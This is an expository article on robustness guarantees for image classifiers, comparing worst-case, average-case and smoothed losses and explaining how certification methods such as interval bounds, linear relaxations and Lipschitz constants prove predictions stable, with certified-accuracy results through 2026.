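# Worst-case, average-case and smoothed robustness of classifiers: what each guarantee rules out

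## Writing down the claim: three orders of averaging and worst case

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. Engineers usually judge it by its accuracy, the share of fresh test inputs it labels correctly. Accuracy is measured on inputs as they come, but cameras add noise, and a person who wants the wrong label can alter the picture on purpose. A classifier with excellent accuracy may fail under changes too small for anyone to see. A robustness guarantee bounds those failures. Such guarantees come in several forms, and which of two classifiers is more robust can depend on the form, so it helps to state the claim exactly before asking how to prove it.

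*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the subject to two groups that independently found that deliberate changes to an input can fool a classifier. Biggio and colleagues, who came from computer security, showed how to evade a trained classifier by solving a minimization problem for the alteration. Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and named the altered inputs adversarial examples, meaning inputs that a person cannot tell from legitimate ones and on which the model errs. Brau and colleagues add that such alterations take little computation to find, but small ones rarely occur by chance. Testing a model with random noise can therefore give very different results from an adversary's search.

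A toy problem from *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) shows that a classifier with a perfect score can still have this weakness. Each image contains one bright line, vertical in the first class and horizontal in the second. Every pixel is also brighter by a tiny amount *a* in the first class and darker by *a* in the second. A linear classifier that sums the pixels and compares the total with a threshold classifies every image correctly. But if the images are five by five and *a* = 0.01, lowering each pixel of a first-class image by slightly more than 0.01 reverses the answer, although the line, which is all a person would notice, has not moved.

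### Three losses at one input

Fix a classifier $f$ and an input $x$ with true label $y$. The 0-1 loss $\ell(f(x),y)$ is 0 if $f(x)=y$ and 1 otherwise. (Training normally minimizes a smoother substitute, because the 0-1 loss is awkward to optimize. The guarantees here concern the 0-1 loss itself.)

The perturbation set contains the changed versions of $x$ that an adversary may choose from. Usually it is a ball of all points $x+\delta$ with $\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon$, where $\delta$ is the shift and $\varepsilon$ the budget. The norm $\|\cdot\|$ is part of the claim. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, the size of a shift is its straight-line length, and under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, it is the largest change to any single coordinate. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) calculate in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.0 allows one pixel of a photograph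 to change by the full 255 brightness levels, or a thousand pixels to change by 8 levels each. The definition also assumes that the true label stays $y$ across the whole set. If the budget is large enough to turn a handwritten 3 into an 8, the loss counts the correct answer, 8, as an error.

A noise distribution is a probability distribution from which a change $\eta$ is drawn at random rather than chosen. Two noise distributions appear below, $P$ for plain averaging and $Q$ for smoothing, because $P$ is often wider than $Q$.

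With these pieces, the worst-case loss at $x$ is

$$W_\varepsilon(x)=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(f(x+\delta),y\big).$$

It is either 0 or 1. A single bad point anywhere in the ball makes it 1, and a value of 0 means that no such point exists. The average loss over noise is

$$A_P(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\eta\sim P}\ \ell\big(f(x+\eta),y\big).$$

Since the loss only takes the values 0 and 1, this mean is a probability: the noise error rate, the chance that the classifier errs on this one input after random noise. The smoothed loss does both things, first averaging over noise and then taking the worst shift:

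$$S_{\varepsilon,Q}(x)=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{\eta\sim Q}\ \ell\big(f(x+\delta+\eta),y\big).$$

Here the adversary chooses a shift before the noise is drawn, and the smoothed loss is the error probability at the adversary's best choice. With no noise, this is the worst-case loss $W_\varepsilon$. With a budget of zero, it is the average loss, which is the noise error rate under $Q$.

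The order of moves matters. If the adversary could see the noise before choosing the shift, the right quantity would be the mean over noise of the maximum over shifts. That is never smaller than the smoothed loss and can be far larger, as the example below shows.

### Three classifiers on a line

Let the input be a single number, $x=0$, with budget $\varepsilon=0.5$. The averaging noise $P$ is uniform between −0.5 and 0.5, and the smoothing noise $Q$ is uniform between −0.1 and 0.1. Three classifiers differ only in where they err.

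| Where the classifier errs | Worst-case loss | Average loss | Smoothed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| only on [0.300, 0.301] | 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| from 0.4 upward | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| from 0.55 upward | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The average loss is the length of the error region inside [−0.5, 0.5], because that interval has length 1. The smoothed loss is the largest fraction of a window of width 0.2 that errors can fill, where the window's centre can be anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5.

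The first classifier errs on a sliver of length 0.001, so its worst-case loss is 1 and no worst-case guarantee is available at this budget. Its average loss of 0.001 rules out errors over more than a thousandth of the interval, but it doesn't rule out an error that somebody can find by looking, such as the one at 0.3005. An adversary who must submit a shifted input *before* the noise is added succeeds with probability at most 0.001/0.2 = 0.005, because the sliver fills at most that fraction of the noise window. If the same adversary sees the noise first, it always succeeds, because a shift of at most 0.401 reaches the sliver from any point in [−0.1, 0.1].

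The second classifier has the same worst-case loss as the first. Its average loss is 0.1, because errors occupy [0.4, 0.5], and this rules out errors over more than a tenth of the interval. But the adversary can shift the input to 0.5, where the window runs from 0.4 to 0.6 and consists entirely of errors, so the noise offers no protection. The smoothed loss therefore distinguishes the two classifiers by the width of their error regions, since noise averages out a very narrow region but not a wide one.

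The third classifier has a worst-case loss of 0, which rules out every error within the budget. Its average loss must also be 0, because the averaging noise never leaves the region that the worst-case guarantee covers. Yet its smoothed loss is 0.25. When the adversary moves the input to the limit of the budget, the noise window again runs from 0.4 to 0.6, and the last quarter of it, from 0.55 on, lies in the error region. A worst-case certificate for radius 0.5 therefore doesn't guarantee the combined system when the model is deployed behind a noisy sensor.

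A smoothed classifier uses noise as a defence, returning the base classifier's most frequent label over noisy copies of the input. Wherever the smoothed loss is below one half, that label is correct at every shift within the budget. The first and third classifiers meet this condition, but the second does not.

### Which losses bound which

Some order does hold among these numbers. Suppose that the smoothing noise never moves an input farther than a distance $r$, which one can call its reach. Then at every input

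$$\mathbb{E}_{\eta\sim Q}\,\ell\big(f(x+\eta),y\big)\ \le\ S_{\varepsilon,Q}(x)\ \le\ W_{\varepsilon+r}(x).$$

The left inequality holds because the adversary can choose a shift of zero, and its best shift is at least as good as that. For the right inequality, take any allowed shift $\delta$ and any value of the noise $\eta$. By the triangle inequality, $\|\delta+\eta\|\le\varepsilon+r$, so $x+\delta+\eta$ lies in the ball of radius $\varepsilon+r$ around $x$, and the loss there is at most $W_{\varepsilon+r}(x)$, the worst loss in that ball. The average loss over the noise is therefore also at most $W_{\varepsilon+r}(x)$ for every allowed shift, including the best one.

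On the line, $\varepsilon+r=0.6$. With smoothing noise but no shift, all three classifiers have an error rate of 0, but each has errors somewhere within a distance of 0.6. Their chains are, in order, 0 ≤ 0.005 ≤ 1, 0 ≤ 1 ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ 0.25 ≤ 1. The owner of the noisy sensor now knows to ask for a worst-case certificate at radius 0.6.

No such order exists when the radii are equal. The first classifier has a smoothed loss of 0.005 and a worst-case loss of 1, while the third has a smoothed loss of 0.25 and a worst-case loss of 0. It is therefore imprecise to call the smoothed guarantee a compromise between the other two, or a weaker version of the worst-case guarantee, without stating the radii.

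In the table, the average loss under the wide noise $P$ never exceeds the smoothed loss, but this depends on the numbers chosen. Five windows of width 0.2, centred at −0.4, −0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0.4, tile the interval [−0.5, 0.5] exactly, so the average over the interval is the mean of the five window averages. The adversary could have picked any of these centres as its shift, so no window average exceeds the smoothed loss, and neither does their mean. If $P$ instead runs from −2 to 2, the third classifier errs on [0.55, 2], a share of 1.45/4, or about 0.36, which is more than its smoothed loss of 0.25.

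The upper bound requires noise with a finite reach, which rules out Gaussian noise, the most popular choice, because it puts some probability on every region of space. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021) point out in *Robustness between the worst and average case* that a worst case over Gaussian perturbations is not meaningful, because the worst one can lie arbitrarily far from $x$. The bound fails, for example, when $Q$ is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1, the budget stays at 0.5, and a classifier errs from 1.0 upward. The worst-case loss is then 0 at every radius below 1, but the smoothed loss is the chance that the noise exceeds five standard deviations, which is tiny (about 3 in 10 million) but above zero. Moving the errors farther out gives the same counterexample for any finite radius.

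There is a repair. Cut the noise off at some distance $r$ and pay for what lies beyond:

$$S_{\varepsilon,Q}(x)\ \le\ W_{\varepsilon+r}(x)+\Pr\big(\|\eta\|>r\big).$$

Noise within $r$ contributes at most the first term, and noise beyond $r$ at most its own probability. On the line, with $r=0.3$, or three standard deviations, the second term is 0.0027, which most people would accept. For images the bound doesn't help. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates, and Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.25 in each of them has a length of about $0.25\times\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or 97. The second term would become small only with $r$ near 97, and no classifier is correct everywhere in a ball of that size. Cohen and colleagues use noise of this strength to certify a radius of 0.5, and they note that the noise is much larger than the perturbations it guards against. Their proof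 therefore can't rely on this bound.

### Averaging over inputs

So far everything has concerned one input. A statement about a model as a whole needs a further step, and the usual step is to average over inputs drawn from the distribution $D$ that the model will face:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,W_\varepsilon(x),\qquad \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,A_P(x),\qquad \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,S_{\varepsilon,Q}(x).$$

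Rice and colleagues present the first two as the measures on which most robustness research has concentrated. Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses*, call the first the adversarial loss and contrast it with the natural loss, the same average with no perturbation. The inequalities of the previous subsection hold at every input, so they still hold after averaging over inputs. In the first and third expressions, the maximum is inside the average over inputs, so the adversary sees each input and chooses a shift for it. If the maximum were outside, the adversary would have to choose one shift for all inputs, which would make it much weaker.

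Averaging over inputs can hide which inputs fail and how often. Suppose that, in the region around each input, a model behaves like the first classifier above for 20% of inputs, like the second for 10%, and like the third for the remaining 70%. The average over inputs of the worst-case loss is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.30. The average of the smoothed loss is 0.2 × 0.005 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.276. These two figures are close even though they mostly describe different inputs. The worst-case figure comes from the first two groups, while the largest part of the smoothed figure comes from the third, where the worst-case loss is zero. The average over both inputs and noise is 0.2 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1, about 0.01. A reported "1% error under noise" could therefore mean that every input fails 1% of the time or that 1% of inputs always fail.

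The standard headline number in the field, certified accuracy, is an average of this kind. Cohen and colleagues define it at radius $r$ as the fraction of the test set that the classifier labels correctly with a prediction that is certifiably constant within distance $r$. Written out for test inputs $x_1,\dots,x_m$, with $R(x_i)$ for the certified radius at $x_i$,

$$\mathrm{CA}(r)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i)=y_i\ \text{and}\ R(x_i)\ge r\big].$$

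The condition inside the brackets is a worst-case property, and the sum outside is an ordinary average. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) gives the corresponding quantity for errors, the mean over test inputs of the indicator that *some* perturbation within the radius produces a wrong label, and notes that it is difficult to compute directly.

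This matters when someone quotes a figure such as the 49% certified accuracy at $\ell_2$ radius 0.5 that Cohen and colleagues reached on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their smoothed classifier has a standard accuracy of 67%. About half of the test images therefore have a guarantee against every shift up to 0.5, another 18% are classified correctly but have no guarantee at that radius, and the remaining third are misclassified even without an adversary. For a new photograph, the 49% is only an estimate of the chance that it will receive a certificate. The test used 500 images, so the standard error is a little over two percentage points, which doesn't account for any difference between future photographs and the test set.

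Brau and colleagues define robust accuracy as the probability that a random input is both correctly classified and robust at radius $\varepsilon$. Certified accuracy on the test set is a lower bound on this, because a certification method may fail to prove that a robust input is robust. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound, because an input that survives one attack may still fall to a better one. Accuracy under attack is therefore never below certified accuracy, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes. Suppose a model labels 900 of 1,000 test inputs correctly, and of those 900, an attack breaks 300 and a certificate covers 500. The robust accuracy on this test set is then between 50% and 60%, with 100 inputs unresolved because they survive the attack but aren't certified.

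The definition has to include the words "correctly classified" because a certificate establishes only that a prediction is stable. Brau and colleagues stress that a model that is confidently wrong at $x$ can have a valid certificate that it stays wrong all around $x$. Fawzi and colleagues give the extreme case of a classifier that returns the same label for every input. It is robust to any perturbation, so counting certificates without checking labels would give it a score of 100%.

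Fawzi and colleagues instead summarize robustness by the average, over inputs, of the distance to the nearest point where the prediction changes. This is also an average of a worst-case quantity, and it can mislead. If the nearest change is at distance 0.01 for half the inputs and 1.99 for the other half, the mean distance is 1.0, the same as for a model where the distance is 1.0 for every input. With a perturbation budget of 0.5, the first model's predictions stay the same on half its inputs and the second's on all of them. Certified accuracy at a stated radius is more useful to anyone who knows the budget, and a curve of it over many radii is better still.

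### Where the smoothed form comes from

Averaging first and taking the worst case second began in the study of algorithms, with a puzzle about linear programming. Solving a linear program means finding the largest value of a linear function subject to linear inequalities. The simplex method does this by moving from corner to corner of the region that the inequalities allow. In practice the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to the size of the problem, but for almost every common version of the method, theorists have built contrived problems that force exponentially many steps. Average-case analysis gave reassuring results for random linear programs, but these convinced few people because real linear programs do not look random. Spielman and Teng (2001), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, quote Alan Edelman's warning that it is a mistake to link a random matrix with the notion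 of a typical one.

Their answer was to let an adversary choose the problem and then to perturb it slightly. With $T(x)$ for the running time on input $x$ and $g$ for a vector of standard Gaussian noise, the smoothed complexity is

$$\max_x\ \mathbb{E}_g\ T\big(x+\sigma\|x\|\,g\big).$$

As $\sigma$ goes to zero, smoothed complexity becomes the worst case, and when the noise is much larger than the input, it becomes the average case. Spielman and Teng proved that the smoothed complexity of a version of the simplex method is polynomial in the size of the problem and in $1/\sigma$. In *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method*, Bach and Huiberts (2025) give that first bound as $\sigma^{-30}d^{55}n^{86}$ for $d$ variables and $n$ constraints. They reduce it to $\sigma^{-1/2}d^{11/4}\log(n)^{7/4}$ and prove that this dependence on $\sigma$ is the best possible up to logarithmic factors.

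The name "smoothed" refers to blurring a plot. In Spielman and Teng's survey, also titled *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, the smoothed complexity is the highest peak in the plot of running time after blurring with a small Gaussian. For the first classifier on the line, the plot of loss against position is a spike of height 1 and width 0.001, and blurring with the window of width 0.2 turns it into a plateau of height 0.005. Blurring also limits how steeply the curve can climb. For Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) includes a proof that the blurred version of any function with values between 0 and 1 changes by at most $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, about 0.8, per unit of distance, even if the original function jumps straight from 0 to 1.

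Crespo and Teramae (2024), in *Smoothed Robustness Analysis*, explicitly extended the scheme to classifiers. Randomized smoothing, the method that builds and certifies the voting classifier mentioned above, is a special case of their version. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) cites the same origins for a different relaxation, which requires correctness on most perturbations instead of all.

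The transfer changes two things. First, Spielman and Teng's adversary may pick any input, while a classifier's adversary starts from a given input and has a budget, and the result is then averaged over inputs. Second, the noise stands for something different. Bach, Black and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* that the original theory never settled what it stands for. For instance, fewer than 0.1% of the entries in real linear programs are non-zero, but the model's noise makes every entry non-zero. Randomized smoothing avoids this difficulty because the classifier's operator generates the noise and knows its distribution exactly. The difficulty returns in full when $Q$ is supposed to describe a camera or a microphone. The first classifier's 0.005 then depends on the device producing noise that is uniform over a width of 0.2, and on the adversary being unable to observe that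 noise before choosing the shift.

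## Proving that no point in a neighbourhood changes the prediction

Proving that a classifier is robust requires an argument that covers infinitely many points in the perturbation set, while a single point where the prediction changes is enough to show that it is not robust. Several methods can produce such proofs for neural networks. They differ in speed and in how often they fail to prove that a robust network is robust.

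### Why a failed attack proves nothing

An attack searches the neighbourhood for a point that changes the prediction. Most attacks compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, take a step that raises the loss, return to the neighbourhood if the step has left it, and repeat. AutoAttack, the usual benchmark, runs four different searches, and an input counts as robust only if all four fail. But any search evaluates the network at finitely many points, so the highest loss it finds is a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

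The classifier from the previous section errs only between 0.300 and 0.301. A thousand random points between −0.5 and 0.5 all miss that interval with probability $0.999^{1000}$, or about 0.37. Following the gradient doesn't help, because the 0-1 loss is flat on both sides of the interval. A tester whose search misses the interval will report no errors, even though the classifier fails at 0.3005.

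Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a similar cycle of defence and attack in deep networks. Adversarial training (training on perturbed examples that an attack has found) stopped attacks that take a single gradient step. Researchers responded with multi-step attacks, others proposed defensive distillation as a defence, and attackers broke that too. Brau and colleagues add that attackers broke some defences merely by tuning their attacks better.

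### The linear case

For a linear classifier, the proof is a short calculation. Suppose the score is $s(x)=3x_1+4x_2-2$ and a positive score means the first class. At the input $(1, 1)$, the score is 5. Shifting the input by $\delta$ changes the score by $3\delta_1+4\delta_2$.

If the budget limits the Euclidean length of the shift, the most harmful direction is opposite to the weight vector. A shift of length $\varepsilon$ in that direction lowers the score by $5\varepsilon$, because the weight vector has length $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$. The score reaches zero at $\varepsilon=1$, at the point (0.4, 0.2). If the budget limits the maximum norm, both coordinates can fall by $\varepsilon$ at once, so the score can drop by $(3+4)\varepsilon$. It reaches zero at $\varepsilon=5/7$, about 0.71, at the point (2/7, 2/7). Both distances are exact, since every smaller shift leaves the score positive.

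With more than two classes, the network $F$ gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest. The margin is the true label's score minus the highest score of any other label, so the prediction is right wherever the margin is positive. A proof must show that the smallest margin in the perturbation set is positive, but this minimum is hard to compute for deep networks. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) notes that finding the exact radius is NP-hard for networks built from ReLUs, the common units that compute $\mathrm{relu}(u)=\max(0,u)$. No known algorithm avoids exponential time on the worst instances. Practical methods therefore look for a lower bound on the smallest margin. If that bound is positive, the prediction is right throughout the set.

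### Interval bounds, layer by layer

Interval bound propagation requires the least computation of these methods. It starts with an interval for each input coordinate, then works layer by layer, computing an interval that must contain each unit's value.

A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$ and adds a vector $b$. If the incoming intervals have centres $c$ and half-widths $r$, the outgoing ones have

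$$c'=Wc+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ is the matrix with every entry made positive. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) gives this step for the first layer, where every half-width is $\varepsilon$. A ReLU turns the interval $[l,u]$ into $[\max(0,l),\max(0,u)]$. After the last layer, the lower end for the true label minus the upper end for another label is a lower bound on the difference between their scores.

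Consider a small network whose input (1, 1) can be perturbed by up to 0.5 in the maximum norm. Its first layer computes $h_1=3x_1+4x_2-2$ and $h_2=x_1-x_2$, and its output is $\mathrm{relu}(h_1)-\mathrm{relu}(h_2)$.

- The centres are 5 and 0, and the half-widths are $3\times0.5+4\times0.5=3.5$ and $0.5+0.5=1$. So $h_1$ lies in [1.5, 8.5] and $h_2$ in [−1, 1].
- After the ReLUs, the intervals are [1.5, 8.5] and [0, 1].
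- The output lies between 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 and 8.5 − 0 = 8.5.

The lower end is positive, which proves that the prediction is constant over the whole square of shifted inputs. The true minimum is 1.5, at (0.5, 0.5). The bound is lower because it combines the smallest possible $h_1$ with the largest possible $h_2$, and no single input produces both.

The slack did no harm here, but it can prevent certification. For example, the score $s=0.5+\mathrm{relu}(u)-\mathrm{relu}(u)$ is 0.5 for every $u$ in [−1, 1] because the two ReLU terms cancel, so no input in the range changes the prediction. Interval arithmetic gives each term the range [0, 1] and treats the terms as unrelated, so it gives their difference the range [−1, 1] and the score the range [−0.5, 1.5]. Because the lower end is negative, it fails to certify a perfectly robust classifier. In real networks, thousands of units depend on the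 same pixels, and the slack grows with every layer.

### Linear relaxations and complete verification

A linear relaxation keeps track of how each unit depends on the input. Instead of two numbers, it encloses every ReLU between two straight lines. On [−1, 1], the ReLU never rises above the line $(u+1)/2$, which joins its two endpoints, and never falls below the line $u/2$. Using the lower line for the added term and the upper line for the subtracted one,

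$$s\ \ge\ 0.5+\frac u2-\frac{u+1}2=0.$$

The $u$ terms now cancel, and the bound improves from −0.5 to 0. This still doesn't certify the classifier, because a score of exactly 0 is a tie. With a constant of 0.6 instead of 0.5, the relaxation would certify it, while intervals would still give −0.4.

Branching removes the remaining slack by splitting the range at $u=0$, where the ReLU bends. Both ReLUs output 0 on the left half and $u$ on the right half, where they cancel, so the score is 0.5 throughout. Plain intervals would still fail on the right half because they treat the two equal outputs as independent, so verifiers combine branching with linear bounds.

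A larger network needs a split for each ReLU whose input may have either sign. In the worst case, 30 such units give $2^{30}$ combinations, about a billion. Branch-and-bound verifiers avoid most of these combinations by computing a relaxed bound for each part, discarding every part whose bound is positive, and splitting only the rest. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) allowed a verifier of this kind up to 600 seconds per image. At that limit, a test set of 10,000 images could take one machine 69 days.

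A verifier can return three answers:

- *Verified* means that the margin is positive throughout the perturbation set, so the worst-case loss is 0. The linear classifier above is verified at a maximum-norm budget of 0.5, where its lowest score is 1.5.
- *Falsified* means that the verifier has produced a point in the set with the wrong label, so the worst-case loss is 1. At a budget of 0.8, the same classifier has a score of −0.6 at (0.2, 0.2), and anyone can confirm this by running the classifier once.
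- *Unknown* means that the verifier has neither a proof nor a counterexample. The bounds may be too loose, or time may have run out.

Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves that no point in the neighbourhood changes the prediction or shows that one does. An incomplete verifier, such as interval propagation, computes a bound and stops, even if the bound doesn't settle the question. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) labels an image "Unknown" whenever the lower bound on its margin is zero or less, and at some budgets all 100 images in a sample get that label. This doesn't show that any of them has an adversarial example, but certified accuracy counts an unknown image the same as one with a known adversarial example.

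A verifier checks one budget at a time. Repeating the check by bisection can find a certified radius, and ten decisive results narrow the range containing it to about a thousandth of its starting width.

### Certificates from a Lipschitz constant

Another approach avoids the search by limiting how fast the network's scores can change. The scores $F$ have Lipschitz constant $L$ if $\|F(x)-F(x')\|_2\le L\,\|x-x'\|_2$ for every pair of inputs $x$ and $x'$. If $L$ is known, the margin at $x$ determines a certified radius.

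To see this, let $y$ be the predicted label and $j$ any other label. After a shift $\delta$, the vector of scores has moved by some vector $v$ of length at most $L\|\delta\|_2$. The difference between the two scores has changed by $v_y-v_j$. This is at most $\sqrt2$ times the length of $v$, with equality when one score falls by exactly as much as the other rises and nothing else moves. Therefore

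$$\big|(F_y-F_j)(x+\delta)-(F_y-F_j)(x)\big|\ \le\ \sqrt2\,L\,\|\delta\|_2 .$$

The prediction cannot change while the right-hand side is smaller than the margin, which gives the radius

$$R(x)=\frac{F_y(x)-\max_{j\neq y}F_j(x)}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

With scores of 2.1, 1.4 and 0.3 and $L=1$, the margin is 0.7 and the radius is 0.7/1.414, or 0.495. With $L=10$, the same scores give a radius of 0.0495. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) treats the general case, which allows other norms. For the maximum norm, the factor $\sqrt2$ becomes 2, because every score can change by the full amount. A classifier with a single score $s$ has a radius of $|s|/L$, without such a factor. For the linear classifier above, this radius is 5/5 = 1, which is the exact distance.

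A large margin at an input does not by itself prove that the prediction stays the same nearby. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of two networks around one image from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. For a standard network, the margin is 10.2 at the image and falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The other network, which has Lipschitz constant 1, has a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image.

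The Lipschitz constant $L$ is hard to determine. When layers are applied in sequence, $L$ is at most the product of their constants. A linear layer's constant is the largest factor by which its matrix can stretch a vector, and a ReLU's is 1. This product is easy to compute but often far larger than $L$. In the cancelling example, the first step turns $u$ into $(u,u)$, which stretches lengths by $\sqrt2$, and the final subtraction contributes another $\sqrt2$. The product is 2, although the score is constant and its true Lipschitz constant is 0. The methods compare as follows on this example.

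| Method | Lower bound on the score for $u$ in [−1, 1] | Radius certified around $u=0$ |
|---|---|---|
| Product of Lipschitz constants | −1.5 | below 0.25 |
| Interval bounds | −0.5 | below 0.5 |
| Linear relaxation | 0 | below 1 |
| Branching with linear bounds | 0.5 (exact) | any |

Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, suspect that slack in the layers' bounds compounds with depth. If the bound for each of twelve layers is 10% too high, the product is too high by a factor of $1.1^{12}$, about 3.1, and every certified radius shrinks by that factor.

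The remedy is to build the network from layers whose constants are exactly 1. Orthogonal matrices work well because they preserve the length of every vector, so the product bound has little slack. Brau and colleagues sort the constructions by how they enforce the constraint. One option is to add a penalty on $\|W^\top W-I\|$ to the training loss, which keeps each matrix only approximately orthogonal. Another is to train a free matrix $\theta$ and use $\exp(\theta-\theta^\top)$ as the layer's weights, which is orthogonal for every $\theta$. In two dimensions, this formula always gives a rotation, and training changes only the angle. A third is to use an optimizer whose steps keep the matrix orthogonal.

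Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) use such an optimizer in *LipNeXt* and had to redesign the rest of the network to match. They prove that a convolution acting on one channel at a time, with edges that wrap around, preserves lengths only if its kernel has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and perhaps flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore replaces convolutions with shifts of some channels, and it replaces the ReLU with an absolute value on a fraction of the coordinates. Attention, the mechanism at the centre of transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant in its usual form. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

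In return for these restrictions, a certificate costs one run of the network, with no search and no time limit.

### Certified accuracies reached by 2026

The table gives results for deterministic certificates. Radii assume pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, so an $\ell_2$ radius of 36/255 allows one colour value to change by 36 brightness levels. AD-CERT and CC-Dist train seven-layer ReLU networks, which branch-and-bound verifiers then certify. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* introduced AD-CERT, and De Palma introduced CC-Dist.

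| Data | Norm and radius | Network and size | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 36/255 | LipNeXt, 512 million parameters | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 72/255 | same network | 92.7% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 108/255 | same network | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | $\ell_2$, 36/255 | LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | $\ell_2$, 1 | LipNeXt, 2 billion, trained for this radius | 41.0% | 22.4% |
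| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 2/255 | AD-CERT, 7 layers | 79.2% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | AD-CERT, 7 layers | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels | $\ell_\infty$, 1/255 | CC-Dist, 7 layers | 28.6% | 14.1% |

The LipNeXt results on CIFAR-10 depend on extra training images from a generative model. Without them, a version with 256 million parameters has a clean accuracy of 85.0% and a certified accuracy of 73.2% at 36/255. On ImageNet, LipNeXt used no generated images, and its lead over earlier work was larger at radius 1 than at 36/255. At radius 1, it raised certified accuracy from 14.2% to 22.4%. At 36/255, the earlier BRONet, from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), reached 40.7% with 86 million parameters and generated images. LipNeXt reached 41.2% with more than twenty times as many parameters,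 although its clean accuracy was higher, at 57.0% against 52.3%.

Certified accuracy falls quickly as the radius grows, so a figure quoted without its radius is nearly meaningless. For that BRONet model on ImageNet, certified accuracy is 40.7% at a radius of 36/255, 30.3% at 72/255 and 21.6% at 108/255.

Results in different norms are not comparable either, so the 81.7% in the first row cannot be compared with the 65.1% at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 2/255. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so changing each by $t$ shifts the image by a Euclidean distance of $\sqrt{3072}\,t$, about $55t$. An $\ell_2$ certificate at 36/255 therefore covers a maximum-norm ball of radius only 0.65/255, less than one brightness level. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* notes that standard Lipschitz networks give only vanishingly small radii in the maximum norm. Specialized designs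 can do better. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* lists SortNet, a network whose Lipschitz constant is 1 in that norm, at 40.4% for the radius 8/255, above every ReLU network in the comparison.

### The gap between attacks and proofs

Robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack if both are measured for the same network, radius and images. The next table gives both for CIFAR-10 in the maximum norm. AD-CERT trains a network partly to imitate a teacher, an adversarially trained network of the same design.

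| Network | Radius | Clean | Survives AutoAttack | Certified | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD-CERT | 2/255 | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% | 3.3% |
| Its teacher | 2/255 | 88.7% | 72.4% | about 0 | about 72% |
| AD-CERT | 8/255 | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% | 0.9% |
| Its teacher | 8/255 | 73.6% | 42.0% | about 0 | about 42% |

An image is unresolved either because it is robust and the verifier was too weak or too slow to prove it, or because it is not robust and the attack failed to find an adversarial example. The size of the gap doesn't show how many images are of each kind. At 8/255, the teacher's robust accuracy could be 42% or close to zero.

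The "about 0" in the table comes from ten images per network, none of which the verifier could settle within 1,000 seconds. With so small a sample, the true share could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. De Palma ran a similar test on 500 images and certified 1.2% of them for a CIFAR-10 teacher at 2/255 and none at 8/255, so the table's figure is about right in those cases. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, De Palma's teacher reached 17.4% at 1/255.

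The results also depend on which test images are used. De Palma's own TinyImageNet network has a certified accuracy of 32.6%, which is higher than its 32.3% accuracy under attack. This would be impossible on the same images, but the certified figure covers only the first 500 test images. On the small ImageNet images, CC-Dist scores 5.6% on the first 500, compared with 14.1% in the main results.

A gap can also leave it unclear which of two networks is more robust. In a controlled comparison at 2/255, AD-CERT's robust accuracy lies between 65.2% and 68.4%, and CC-Dist's lies between 59.8% and 70.0%. AD-CERT has the higher certified accuracy, but CC-Dist has the higher accuracy under attack.

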